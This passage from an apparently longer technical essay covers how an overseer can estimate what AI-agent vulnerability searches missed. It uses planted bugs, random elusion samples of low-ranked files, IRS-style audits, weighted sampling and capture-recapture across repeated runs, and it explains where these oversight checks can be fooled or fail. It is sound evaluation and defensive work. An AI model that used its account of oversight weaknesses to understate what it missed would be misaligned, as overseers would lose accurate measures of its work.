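However, the setup exaggerated the contrast. Most of the natural bugs needed a memory checker that Bundt and colleagues had not turned on, and 17 of them needed different command-line options. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four natural bugs in one program. Even so, a high score on planted bugs was a poor guide to performance on natural ones.

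Planted bugs may also behave differently from real ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) used a collection of artificial versions of known Java vulnerabilities, and only about 4% of them failed in the same way as the originals. Another problem is that the planting tool can share weaknesses with the search tool. *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (2019) raises this concern about EvilCoder, which plants bugs using automatic code analysis and so may bias tests of other analysis tools. If the same language model plants the bugs and ranks the files, it may well plant only the kinds of bug it would look for when ranking.

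### Spreading planted bugs across the ranking

Planted bugs can measure how likely the search is to find a bug in each tier of the ranking. They can't show where natural bugs are, because the overseer chose the locations. The overseer should rank the clean program, plant the same number of bugs at random locations in each tier, and then rank the program again. If the changed files rise sharply in the ranking, either the model detected something dangerous or the planting left a visible mark.

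Suppose that an overseer plants 20 bugs in each tier of a ranking with scores from 1 to 5, treating scores 1 and 2 as one tier:

| File score | Planted | Found | Assumed share of natural bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 14 | 50% |
| 4 | 20 | 10 | 25% |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | 15% |
| 1 or 2 | 20 | 0 | 10% |

The agents found 26 of the 80 planted bugs, or 33%, but that figure depends on planting equal numbers in each tier. Weighting each tier's recall by its assumed share of natural bugs gives an overall recall of 0.5 × 70% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 10% + 0.1 × 0%, or 49%. The shares must come from other evidence, such as random samples of low-ranked code. With only 20 bugs in a tier, finding none is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 14%.

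Planted bugs can also give an estimate of how many natural bugs a tier contains. If agents find 14 of 20 planted bugs and 35 natural ones in the same files, the estimated total of natural bugs is 35 × 20 / 14, or 50, so about 15 remain. This calculation assumes that both kinds are equally easy to find. If planted bugs are easier to find, it underestimates how many natural bugs remain. For the three programs in Bundt and colleagues' study, the estimate would be zero natural bugs, when there were at least 50.

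The way a bug is planted can reveal it. In some AI Cyber Challenge tasks, systems had to search a recent change to a program. According to Zhang and colleagues, the changes with target vulnerabilities altered 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without altered at least 3,200. A system could have told them apart by length alone. An overseer can guard against such cues by making harmless edits of similar size in other files and removing the change history.

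It's also best to plant at most one bug per file, because Pushkar and colleagues found that recall dropped in C files with several bugs.

A bug that an attacker could trigger is hardest to plant in low-ranked files, since many only define constants or run during testing. The overseer should therefore record how often planting failed in each tier. If competent attempts to plant a working vulnerability fail in nearly every file that scored 1, that is some evidence that the model was right to rank those files last.

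## Sampling the code the agent ranked low

Planted bugs can measure how well a search detects bugs in low-ranked files, but not how many natural bugs those files contain. The most direct way to find out is to closely inspect a random sample of them. This test doesn't need records of past bugs, and it works even if the ranking is wrong, because a dangerous file that the model underrated is as likely to be picked as any other low-ranked file.

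The method comes from legal document review, where lawyers use software to find relevant documents in large collections. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines the elusion rate as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. For a code search, it is the share of low-ranked files that contain the kind of bug the agents were looking for.

### The test step by step

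1. Freeze the ranking. Save the version of the code, the list of files, their scores and the cut-off before anyone inspects a sampled file.
2. Draw the sample with a random number generator, and save the settings so that someone else can repeat the draw.
3. Inspect the sampled files at least as hard as the agents inspected the top tier.
4. Divide the number of faulty files by the number sampled to estimate the elusion rate.
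5. Convert the elusion rate to recall.

Freezing the ranking prevents people from re-ranking files after they see the sample's results. If someone moves a file above the cut-off because the sample exposed a bug in it, the remaining files will seem cleaner than the full set that the search skipped. The list to sample from should include files that the harness discarded, but not low-ranked files that the log shows an agent read in full.

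The overseer shouldn't ask an agent to choose files "at random", because it may favour certain names or directories.

A quick look at each sampled file would find few bugs and make the ranking look better than it is. Each file should therefore get the same tools, budget and list of bug types as a top-ranked file, and preferably more. It also helps to mix in some top-ranked files without telling the inspectors which are which, because an inspector who knows that a file scored 1 may expect to find nothing.

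Someone also has to confirm every reported bug. If inspectors wrongly flag one clean file in a hundred, a sample of 300 clean files will produce about three false reports, which will look like an elusion rate of 1%.

### From a sample to an estimate of recall

Suppose a program has 10,000 low-ranked files, the overseer samples 300, and none is faulty. As with a perfect back-test score, the true elusion rate may still be above zero. Since 0.99 to the power of 300 is about 0.05, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 1%, so up to 100 faulty files may remain. When a sample contains no faulty files, dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately this bound.

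This bound assumes that the inspectors notice every faulty file. If they notice only half, up to about 200 faulty files may remain. Missing half is realistic for human inspectors. Yu and colleagues cite work by Hatton in which people inspecting code missed 47% of the defects on average.

Now suppose three of the 300 files are faulty. The estimated elusion rate is 1%, or an estimated 100 faulty files. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21% to 2.9%, or about 21 to 290 files.

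To convert this to recall, write F for the number of faulty files the search found, N for the number of low-ranked files and e for the elusion rate. Then:

recall = F / (F + e × N)

If the search found 60 faulty files above the cut-off and an estimated 100 lie below it, its estimated recall is 60 / (60 + 100), or about 38%. Recall would be 17% with 290 faulty files below the cut-off, and 74% with 21. These figures count faulty files rather than individual bugs.

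The search missed more faulty files than it found, even with an elusion rate of only 1%, because it skipped so many files. Even if the sample had contained no faulty files, up to 100 could have remained among the skipped files, so the sample would have shown only that recall was probably at least 38%.

The formula also leaves out faulty files above the cut-off that agents read without noticing the bug. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from ACEDS, an association of legal document specialists, warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall for this reason. It recommends sampling the reviewed documents too.

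Suppose the search covered 2,000 files above the cut-off, found 60 faulty and cleared the other 1,940. The overseer has inspectors reread 200 of the cleared files, and four turn out to be faulty. At that 2% rate, about 39 of the 1,940 cleared files are faulty. The total is now 60 + 39 + 100, or 199, and recall falls from 38% to 30%.

The second sample also separates the two kinds of miss. About 99 of the 199 faulty files were above the cut-off, so ranking recall is 50%. The agents noticed 60 of those 99, a detection rate of 61%. The overseer would therefore have reason to change both the ranking and the way agents inspect files.

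### How large a sample to draw

A larger sample narrows the range. The following table assumes that 1% of the sampled files are faulty at every sample size and that the search found 60 faulty files. It leaves out the 39 faulty files that agents read without noticing the fault.

| Files sampled | Faulty files in the sample | Estimated faulty files below the cut-off | 95% range | Range for recall |
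|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 100 | 21 to 290 | 17% to 74% |
| 1,200 | 12 | 100 | 52 to 174 | 26% to 54% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 100 | 68 to 142 | 30% to 47% |

Sampling four times as many files narrows the range for recall by about half. The formula for these ranges treats the 10,000 files as a very large population, so the true range for a sample of 3,000 is a little narrower than the table shows.

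Such samples are affordable with AI agents. Anthropic's runs on OpenBSD cost less than about $20 each on average. At that price, 300 inspections would cost less than $6,000 and 3,000 less than $60,000, though closer inspection would cost more.

The right sample size also depends on how the overseer plans to use the result. If they plan to extend any search with recall below 80%, a sample of 300 files with three faulty ones is enough, because the whole range for recall is below 80%. If they need to know whether recall is above 40%, even 3,000 files may not be enough.

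### How lawyers use elusion tests

In American lawsuits, each side often has to search its own records and hand over the relevant documents. The other side can't see what the search left out, much like an overseer who receives only a list of bugs.

In a patent dispute over a cooling fan worn around the neck, the companies Deal Genius and O2COOL disagreed about whether Deal Genius had produced all the relevant emails. An order that both accepted required Deal Genius to run an elusion test. The law firm Sidley explains that such a test uses a random sample from the "null set". In this case, the null set combined the documents that matched no search term with those that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant.

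According to the decision on FindLaw, the null set contained 590,706 documents. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found two that it should have produced. This implies an elusion rate of 0.08%, or about 490 missed documents (95% range about 60 to 1,780). Whether that is acceptable depends on how many relevant documents the search had already found and how important the missed ones were.

The null set is useful for code searches because it covers both kinds of miss. An overseer who only wants to know overall recall can combine the low-ranked files with those that agents read and cleared, then draw one sample. Sampling the two groups separately also shows whether the ranking or the inspection needs work.

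An elusion test works no matter how the search chose its documents. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes *City of Rockford*, a case in which the two sides had agreed to search by keyword. Lawyers more often use elusion tests with software that predicts which documents are relevant, but the judge required one here as part of a reasonable search and found the extra work proportionate. An overseer can likewise test an agent that chose its own files and never wrote down a ranking, by sampling from the files that no agent opened, according to the log.

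Lewis and colleagues describe a more direct way to measure recall. People outside the main review label a random sample of the whole collection, then check what share of its relevant documents the search found. This counts every kind of miss, because the sample includes documents from above and below the cut-off.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the search has to find:

- all 14 relevant documents in a sample that contains 14
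- 45 of 50
- 135 of 158
- 380 of 457

With 14 documents, a good search could fail because of a single labelling mistake. Larger samples tolerate some misses but require more reading. In the example with 199 faulty files among 12,000, inspectors would have to read about 850 random files to find 14 faulty ones, and about 3,000 to find 50. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* says that partly because of this extra reading, elusion tests are joining or replacing direct estimates as the legal industry's preferred method.

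Legal teams often misuse elusion tests by repeating them. They review documents until they seem to have found nearly all the relevant ones, then check a sample of the rest. If the sample contains a relevant document, they train the software on the sample, continue the review and test again. Lewis and colleagues show that this makes the final result too optimistic, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck.

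With an elusion rate of 1%, a sample of 300 files has about a 5% chance of containing no faulty files. If the team runs ten such tests at the same elusion rate, the chance that at least one sample contains none is about 40%. The overseer should therefore ask for the results of every test, including those that failed. Statisticians have also designed stopping rules that allow for repeated checks.

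### Sampling some tiers more heavily

Some low-ranked files are more likely to be faulty than others, so an overseer may want to sample the riskier tiers more heavily. This is sound as long as every file has some chance of selection and the overseer knows that chance. To estimate the total number of faulty files, the overseer counts each faulty file in the sample as 1 divided by its chance of selection. A file with a 1% chance counts as 100 files, because on average the draw picks one in every 100 like it. Statisticians call this the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, after the two people who published it in 1952.

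The next table divides the 10,000 low-ranked files by score and samples 300 of them.

| File score | Files | Files sampled | Chance of selection | Faulty files found | Weight of each | Estimated faulty files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,000 | 150 | 7.5% | 3 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The estimated total is 70 faulty files. Without the weights, the 4 faulty files in the sample of 300 would give an estimate of 133, nearly twice as many, because half of the sample came from the riskiest fifth of the files.

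This design is weakest in the lowest tier, where one faulty file in the sample would have raised the estimate from 70 to 170. Finding none in 50 is also consistent with up to about 290 faulty files in that tier. A sample of 50 is too small if the overseer's main worry is that the model has wrongly dismissed whole areas of the code.

Sampling by tier improves the overall estimate only slightly. If the true shares of faulty files in the three tiers were 2%, 1% and 0.2%, the most precise way to split a sample of 300 files would be about 105, 112 and 83. The standard error (the typical size of the random error) would be 46 faulty files, compared with 51 for a simple random sample of the same size. The lowest tier has so many files that it gets more than a quarter of the sample, even though its files are a tenth as likely to be faulty as those in the top tier. The main advantage of sampling by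 tier is that the overseer can decide how much to learn about each tier.

An overseer can also predict how likely each file is to be faulty and use that to set its chance of selection. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed this approach in *Active Testing* to measure how often a machine learning model makes mistakes when checking each answer takes a lot of work. They draw test items one at a time and favour those they expect the model to get wrong. A plain average of the results would overstate the error rate, because the chosen items are harder than usual.

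They correct for this with weights introduced in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). Suppose that someone draws M items from a pool of N, and that the item drawn at step m had a chance q of being chosen at that step. Its weight is:

v = 1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1)

To estimate the share of faulty files, the overseer multiplies each result (1 for faulty, 0 for clean) by its weight and averages the products. If every remaining file has the same chance of being drawn at each step, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the ordinary average of the results. In a sample of 300 files from 10,000, the first file drawn has a weight of 0.13 if its chance of being drawn was ten times the average, and 9.7 if its chance was a tenth of the average.

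The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, as long as every file has some chance of being drawn. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the only possible advantage over a simple random sample is therefore a smaller random error. Poor predictions can make that error larger, because a faulty file that seemed safe gets a very large weight if it is drawn.

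Kossen and colleagues say that making these predictions with the model under test takes little computation but is generally unwise, because the predictions can never differ from the model's own answers. They had better results with different or more capable models, and found that random forests, a simple kind of statistical model, could help to test neural networks. For a code search, this suggests setting each file's chance of selection with a different model from the one that ranked the files, or with a measure such as recent changes.

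Document reviewers have tried a similar method. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes AutoStop, which is more likely to select higher-ranked documents. It estimates how many documents are relevant and how uncertain that estimate is. AutoStop needs about 20 gigabytes of memory for 15,000 documents, and the requirement grows with the square of the number of documents. It would need about 73 gigabytes for the 28,750 Firefox files that Yu and colleagues studied.

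### What random tax audits add

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long combined a ranked search with a random sample. It chooses most ordinary audits with the help of a risk score that predicts which tax returns need a large correction. Its National Research Program audits a random sample of returns, including some whose scores are too low to prompt an ordinary audit. The IRS uses these random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to train the risk score, as *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains.

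The IRS does not train the score on its ordinary audits. Those audits mostly cover returns that earlier scores had flagged, so they would show little about the returns that the score underrates. Similarly, bugs found in files ranked above a cut-off can confirm that some of those files belonged there, but they can't show which low-ranked files should have been ranked higher.

The overseer can therefore use the faulty files in a random sample to improve the ranking, as well as for the estimate. If all three in the earlier example lacked a permission check, the overseer could change the ranking prompt to tell the agent to look for missing permission checks. The overseer would then need a fresh sample to test the new ranking, having adjusted the prompt to fit the first one.

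Examiners in the research audits also go through a return almost line by line, while an ordinary audit concentrates on specific issues. An inspector who checks a sampled file only for the bug types on the original list may likewise miss a type that the search left out.

Henderson and colleagues used audit data from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate underpayment across all taxpayers. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment brought in plenty of money but badly biased the estimate. Replacing even a small share of those choices with random ones greatly reduced the bias, but didn't guarantee that it was eliminated.

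Their own method does provide that guarantee. It groups returns by predicted risk, chooses groups in proportion to their average risk, and then picks returns at random within each group. Because they know each return's chance of selection, they can apply Horvitz-Thompson weights. The method raised about as much money as the alternatives, but its estimates varied more. A harness could similarly audit low-ranked files throughout the search by giving each one a small, known chance of inspection.

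The program's sample shrank from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 in recent years as resources declined, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. For 2021, the IRS chose only 1,500 of these by a method that gave every return a chance of selection. It chose the other 2,500 because they were likely to need a large correction.

IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the overall estimate less certain and could make it harder to estimate errors for particular types of income. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, has fallen from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500 a year. A code sample has the same problem when an overseer divides the results by bug type. Finding three faulty files in a sample of 300 gives a rough estimate of how many files are faulty, but hardly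 any information about whether memory errors or permission errors are more common.

### When bugs are rare

The main objection to random sampling is that it takes a lot of reading when few files are faulty. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) gives an example in which a sample has to contain about 385 relevant documents, the usual number for estimating a percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence. If 1% of the documents are relevant, reviewers have to read about 38,500 to find that many. The program in the earlier example had only 199 faulty files, so no sample could contain 385.

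Known vulnerabilities are even rarer. Yu and colleagues simulated a search of Firefox in which a statistical model updated its ranking as inspectors read files. The simulated inspectors found 95% of the 271 files with known vulnerabilities after reading 20% of all files. About 14 of those files remained among the 23,000 unread ones, or roughly one in 1,600.

A random sample of 300 unread files would contain none of those 14 about 83% of the time. In that case, the overseer would calculate an upper bound of about 230 remaining vulnerable files and could conclude only that recall was at least 53%, when it was actually 95%.

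A larger sample helps, but slowly. To show that recall is at least 90%, the overseer would need to sample about 2,250 files and find none vulnerable. The search did meet that standard, but a sample of that size would have only about a 24% chance of containing no vulnerable files, because on average it would include one or two of the 14. If the overseer allowed for a few vulnerable files, the sample would have to be even larger.

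A random sample is therefore much better at exposing a bad ranking than at confirming an excellent one. If a ranking has left hundreds of faulty files below the cut-off, inspecting a few hundred of the files there will probably find some. But a sample of that size can't reliably distinguish a ranking that left a dozen faulty files from one that left a hundred. It also can't rule out a catastrophic bug, since a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including the one file in 10,000 that contains it.

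The overseer can reduce the work of sampling by first removing files that cannot add a distinct fault. If a simple program can establish that 4,000 of the 10,000 low-ranked files are exact copies of other files, the overseer can sample from the remaining 6,000, as long as the originals are on the list or the search has already covered them. If a sample of 300 contains no faulty files, the upper bound is then about 60 distinct faulty files instead of about 100. The overseer shouldn't remove files just because a model rated them safe, since the sample is meant to test that rating.

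### When the inspector misses the same bugs

Sampling may also fail if the same model ranks the files and inspects the sample. If the model doesn't recognise some type of flaw, it may rank files containing that flaw low, find nothing wrong with them in the sample, and give the overseer a misleadingly low elusion rate. Using another company's model as the inspector may not help, because all six models missed one of the flaws in the WordPress tests described earlier.

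Tax examiners have a similar problem. According to GAO, the IRS estimates that they miss nearly half of the income tax that individuals underreport. To correct for this, the IRS compares different examiners' results and estimates what the best one would have found. For 2014 to 2016, the correction raised estimated underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

The correction varies by type of income. For sole proprietors, it raised the estimate of missing tax from $34 billion to $80 billion, which implies that examiners found about 43% of it, compared with 52% for individuals overall. A single detection rate for all types of bug could be misleading in the same way.

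Comparing examiners can't reveal mistakes that all of them miss. In a trial on the returns of people with incomes above $30 million, the IRS had a second group of examiners, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers, look for possible problems independently. They generally identified different issues from the usual examiners. If the usual examiners rarely detect those issues, even the corrected estimate would omit them.

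IRS officials also said they can't audit the same taxpayer twice, which makes the correction hard to check. A code search has no such restriction, so several models and a human expert can read the same sampled file, and a fuzzer can test the same program.

Shared blind spots do less harm if the overseer wants to judge only the ranking. Suppose the model notices half of all faulty files, both during the search and when it inspects the sample. It found 60 faulty files above the cut-off, so the estimate there is 120, and the estimate below the cut-off rises from 100 to 200. Recall is then 60 out of 320, or 19%, half the earlier figure. But ranking recall is 120 out of 320, or 38%, which matches the earlier figure because the detection rate cancels out.

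The calculation works only if the model detects bugs equally well above and below the cut-off. That is doubtful for flaws in routine-looking code, because whatever makes a file seem safe during ranking may also make the model miss the flaw during inspection. If the model detects half of the faulty files above the cut-off but only a quarter of those below it, the estimates become 120 faulty files above and 400 below, and ranking recall falls to 23%.

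The overseer can measure part of this problem by mixing files with planted bugs into the sample. If the inspectors find 12 of 20 planted bugs, their detection rate is about 60%, and the estimate of 100 faulty files rises to about 167. The search found 60 faulty files, so its recall would be about 26%. This corrects only for bugs that resemble the planted ones. The estimate will still leave out any type of bug that none of the inspectors can recognise and nobody thought to plant.

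## Estimating missed bugs from repeated searches

When two searches of the same program report nearly the same bugs, there may be few left to find. When they report mostly different bugs, there are probably many more. Capture-recapture, as biologists call it, uses this overlap to estimate the total. Geer (2015) recommends the method to people who measure computer security and explains it with frogs in a pond. Someone catches some frogs, marks them and lets them go, then catches a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the frogs.

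The method requires no records of past bugs and no planted bugs. But it counts only bugs that the searches had some chance of finding. Two agents that follow the same ranking skip the same code, so the estimate excludes any bugs there.

### The estimate from two searches

Suppose that a program has N bugs, that the first search finds each one with probability p1, and that the second finds each one with probability p2. On average, the first search finds N × p1 bugs, the second finds N × p2, and N × p1 × p2 turn up in both. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves N. If the searches find n1 and n2 bugs and have m in common, the estimate is therefore:

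N = n1 × n2 / m

A second search can be used to estimate the recall of the first. Suppose the first search finds 40 bugs and the second finds 50, of which 20 were already on the first list. The first search's recall is then about 20/50, or 40%, so its 40 bugs imply a total of about 100. Together the two searches found 70 different bugs, so they both missed about 30.

The formula fails if the searches have no bugs in common, and it tends to give too high a total when they have only a few. Chapman's correction reduces both problems:

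N = (n1 + 1) × (n2 + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

In the example, it gives 99 instead of 100.

The estimate depends on three assumptions. First, both searches must cover the same set of bugs, so they must run on the same version of the code. If engineers fix the first search's bugs before the second begins, the overlap will be close to zero and the estimate far too high. Second, the searches must be independent, which rules out agents that read each other's reports. Third, within each search, every bug must have the same chance of being found, though one search may be better than the other overall.

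The next table shows how the estimate changes when the second and third assumptions fail. Each row gives average results for a program with 200 bugs.

| How the searches behave | First search | Second search | In common | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each finds a random half of the bugs | 100 | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Each finds 80% of 100 easy bugs and 10% of 100 hard ones | 90 | 90 | 65 | 125 |
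| Both stop at the same cut-off, with 100 bugs below it, and find 60% of the rest | 60 | 60 | 36 | 100 |
| One finds 60% of 100 memory errors and 10% of 100 permission errors, and the other does the reverse | 70 | 70 | 12 | 408 |

In the second row, both searches find the easy bugs, so they overlap more than independent searches with the same recall would. Together they find 115 bugs, and the overseer concludes that about 10 remain when 85 do. In the third row, the estimate exactly matches the number of bugs above the cut-off, but that covers only half the program. In the last row, the searches specialise in different bugs and rarely overlap, so the estimate is too high.

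The estimate requires only one of the two searches to give every bug an equal chance of being found, provided the searches are otherwise independent. Inspecting a random sample of files comes closer to this than another ranked search does, although inspectors may still notice some kinds of bug more easily than others.

### False reports and mismatched reports

False reports also raise the estimate if each search produces different ones, because they add to n1 and n2 but not to m. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, measured this effect on a very large computer-checked mathematical proof. They used a simple text search to find where the proof uses each of its definitions, and compared the results with a complete list from the compiled files. The text search had a precision of 81.8%, and capture-recapture gave 1.22 times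 the true number of uses between files. With a better text search, which had a precision of 87.4%, it gave 1.14 times the true number.

These factors are close to 1 divided by the precision, and Takamatsu and colleagues show that the uncorrected formula overestimates by exactly that much when one list is complete and correct. If both searches of a program have a precision of 80% and their false reports never coincide, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 / (0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.6.

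Different runs sometimes make the same false report. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran each of five Claude configurations five times on each of ten small JavaScript programs. One program builds a database query from a visitor's text in an unsafe way, then passes it to a stand-in function that only prints it. There is no database to attack, yet all 25 runs on that program reported a flaw. A false report like this adds to the overlap between runs and looks especially reliable. Someone therefore has to confirm the reports before counting them, even those that every run makes.

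The overseer also has to decide when two reports describe the same bug. If one agent cites the line where bad input enters and another cites the line where it does harm, a program that matches reports by line number will count two bugs. This reduces the overlap and raises the estimate. Matching by file alone has the opposite effect, because it merges different bugs.

### The record in software inspection

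According to *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997), Mills first applied the capture-recapture formula to software, using a mixture of planted and natural bugs. Basin later used a second tester instead of planted bugs. Eick and colleagues applied the method in 1992 to inspections in which several people read the same design document separately before meeting to discuss it.

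Eick and colleagues studied 13 review sessions, but nobody knew how many faults the documents contained. They could check the estimates only by asking the inspectors, who found them plausible. This is weak support, because an inspector who has overlooked a fault has no reason to think it exists.

Later tests used documents with a known number of errors. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for spelling and grammar mistakes in a text. The basic method underestimated the total. They improved the method by separating the mistakes that many readers found from those that few did, so that the mistakes in each group were closer in difficulty.

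Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected. One document, a 17-page description of a cash machine, had 29 known defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the method could substantially underestimate the number of defects. For four or more inspectors, they recommended a version that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.

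Even that version was sometimes far off, according to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method* (Briand, El Emam and Freimut, 1998). Such extreme errors were rare, but the paper's aim was to avoid them, because someone who sees a single estimate can't tell whether it is one of them. Another method sorts the defects by how many inspectors found each one, fits a falling curve and extends it to estimate the total. This method can also be far off. In one inspection, five people found 13 of 15 defects, and at least two people found each of the 13. The fitted curve fell so slowly that it gave an estimate of 28 defects. Briand, El Emam and Freimut therefore devised a procedure for choosing between the two methods based on the data, and it avoided the extreme errors in their tests.

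Four agents cost much less than four human inspectors, but making sure the agents are independent is harder than running enough of them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents based on the same model started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name.

### Anthropic's swarm

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment on 15 open-source projects offers a rare chance to apply the formula to two large searches by agents. In the first search, separate agents each examined an assigned part of the projects' core directories, and together they found 21 vulnerabilities. The second search used the swarm of 45 agents described earlier. These agents chose where to look and shared what they learned on a forum, and an additional agent decided whether each finding was real and new. The swarm found 266 vulnerabilities, including 12 that the first search had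 also found.

About half of the swarm's vulnerabilities, or roughly 133, were in the core directories. If the 12 shared ones were all there, Chapman's formula gives:

(21 + 1) × (133 + 1) / (12 + 1) − 1 = about 226

The two searches found 21 + 133 − 12 = 142 different vulnerabilities in the core, out of an estimated total of about 226. That leaves about 84 unfound and puts the searches' combined recall there at 63%. The usual 95% range for the total is wide, from about 154 to 298, because the searches had only 12 vulnerabilities in common. The swarm's count of 133 is also uncertain because it is based on the word "half". If the swarm found 120 vulnerabilities in the core, the estimated total is 204, and if it found 146, the total is 248.

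Putting all 266 into the formula would give about 451, but this number has no good justification. The agents in the first search were told to stay in the core, so they had almost no chance of finding the swarm's other 133 vulnerabilities. The calculation would assume that the swarm's recall in the core (12 out of 21, or 57%) was the same everywhere else. That might be true, but neither search provides evidence for it. An estimate for the rest of the code would need a second search there.

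The figure of 226 for the core could be too low or too high. Both searches used Claude Mythos Preview, so they probably found and missed many of the same flaws, which would make it too low. But the swarm's agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of vulnerability, while the first group stuck to their assigned locations. These differences may have reduced the overlap and made the figure too high.

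An odds ratio can show how much this matters. An odds ratio of 2 means the swarm's odds of finding a vulnerability were twice as high for those the first search had found as for those it had missed. Independent searches have an odds ratio of 1. The uncorrected formula puts the number of vulnerabilities both searches missed at 9 × 121 / 12, or about 91, where 9 and 121 are the numbers that only one search found. For any other odds ratio, the overseer multiplies 91 by that ratio.

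| Odds ratio | Missed by both searches | Total in the core |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45 | 187 |
| 1 | 91 | 233 |
| 2 | 182 | 324 |
| 8 | 726 | 868 |

The overlap of two lists can't reveal which row is right, because each row fits the same three counts equally well.

The first search also used only 6.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, while the swarm used 27 million. This difference makes it misleading to compare 21 with 266, but it doesn't invalidate the formula, which allows one search to find more than the other. The swarm found vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 64 after 6.5 million tokens, perhaps 32 in the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability when it counts only the core.

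### How much identical runs differ

An overseer who has only one search method can run the same search again, and the results often change. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* warns that a second run of its auditing agent sometimes leads to entirely different results, and advises repeating the audit, possibly with another model.

Tal and colleagues, who work for the security company Snyk, compared Claude's findings over five runs with a reference list from Snyk's conventional code scanner. Claude was more consistent when its findings were on the list. Of 158 such findings, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 findings that were not on the list, 22 appeared in all five runs and 80 in only one. Some of the 161 were mistakes, but at least one was probably a real flaw that the scanner had missed. Tal and colleagues matched these extra findings by line number as well as type, so they may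 have counted some twice.

Claude Opus 4.6 at medium effort matched 25 findings on the reference list, and all 25 appeared in every run. An estimate based on overlap between runs would put the number of missed bugs at zero, although the list had 44 entries and the model's average recall was 68%. In all five runs on the largest program, the same model at high effort missed every listed flaw that let a visitor manipulate a file path. It tended to report a representative example of a repeated flaw and leave out the others.

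### Ten scans of Pillow

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what repeating a search adds. The IBM team built a system that turns fixes for past vulnerabilities into search rules. An ordinary program first lists every function call that matches a rule. A simple filter then discards the calls that look safe, and a language model judges the rest.

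They ran the system ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images. The first two stages gave the same result each time, reducing 30,594 matches to 8,115 places for the model to judge. Any differences between runs therefore came from the model, GPT-5-mini.

Each of the ten runs reported between 125 and 147 places as faulty, but the places varied from run to run. Together, the runs reported 243 different places, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

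| Number of runs | Different places reported, on average | Share of the ten-run total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

The table also provides a test of the two-search formula. Two runs report about 134 places each and have about 102 in common, so the formula estimates a total of 134 × 134 / 102, or about 176. The ten runs together found at least 67 more than that. An overseer who stopped after two runs would have expected about 10 more places, when at least 77 were left to find. The odds ratio between two runs is therefore nearly 8 or higher, so identical runs are far from independent.

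Almost all the variation between runs came from inconsistent verdicts on the same places. In 1,061 of the 1,087 cases where one run left out a place that another reported, the model had examined the place and judged it a false alarm. It judged places in small batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together. The places with inconsistent verdicts were in only 153 of 1,345 batches. A confidence interval that treats each place as independent evidence will therefore be too narrow.

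Using stronger models made little difference. Together, ten runs of GPT-5-mini reported 97% to 99% of what each of three other GPT models reported in a single run, though some of the other models' runs cost over five times as much as a GPT-5-mini run. All the models had the same 8,115 places to judge, so none could find a bug anywhere else.

That limit mattered far more than the variation. Of the 21 vulnerabilities later disclosed in this version of Pillow, only five had reached the model. Fourteen matched no rule, eight of them because the system had no rules for their type of vulnerability. The filter discarded the remaining two.

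Over ten runs, the model reported four of the five at least once, while a typical run reported only one. Repetition therefore raised recall across all 21 vulnerabilities from about 5% to 19%. More runs improved the detection rate in the earlier equation but left ranking recall at 5 out of 21, so even a perfect model could not have exceeded 24%.

Changing how a search selects code can uncover bugs that rerunning the same search would miss. Wu and colleagues also compared their IBM system with agent harnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Visa on an old version of wolfSSL, a library for encrypted communication. That version had 64 vulnerabilities that wolfSSL's developers later disclosed. The IBM system found 35 of them with two models' results combined, and the other three harnesses together found eight more.

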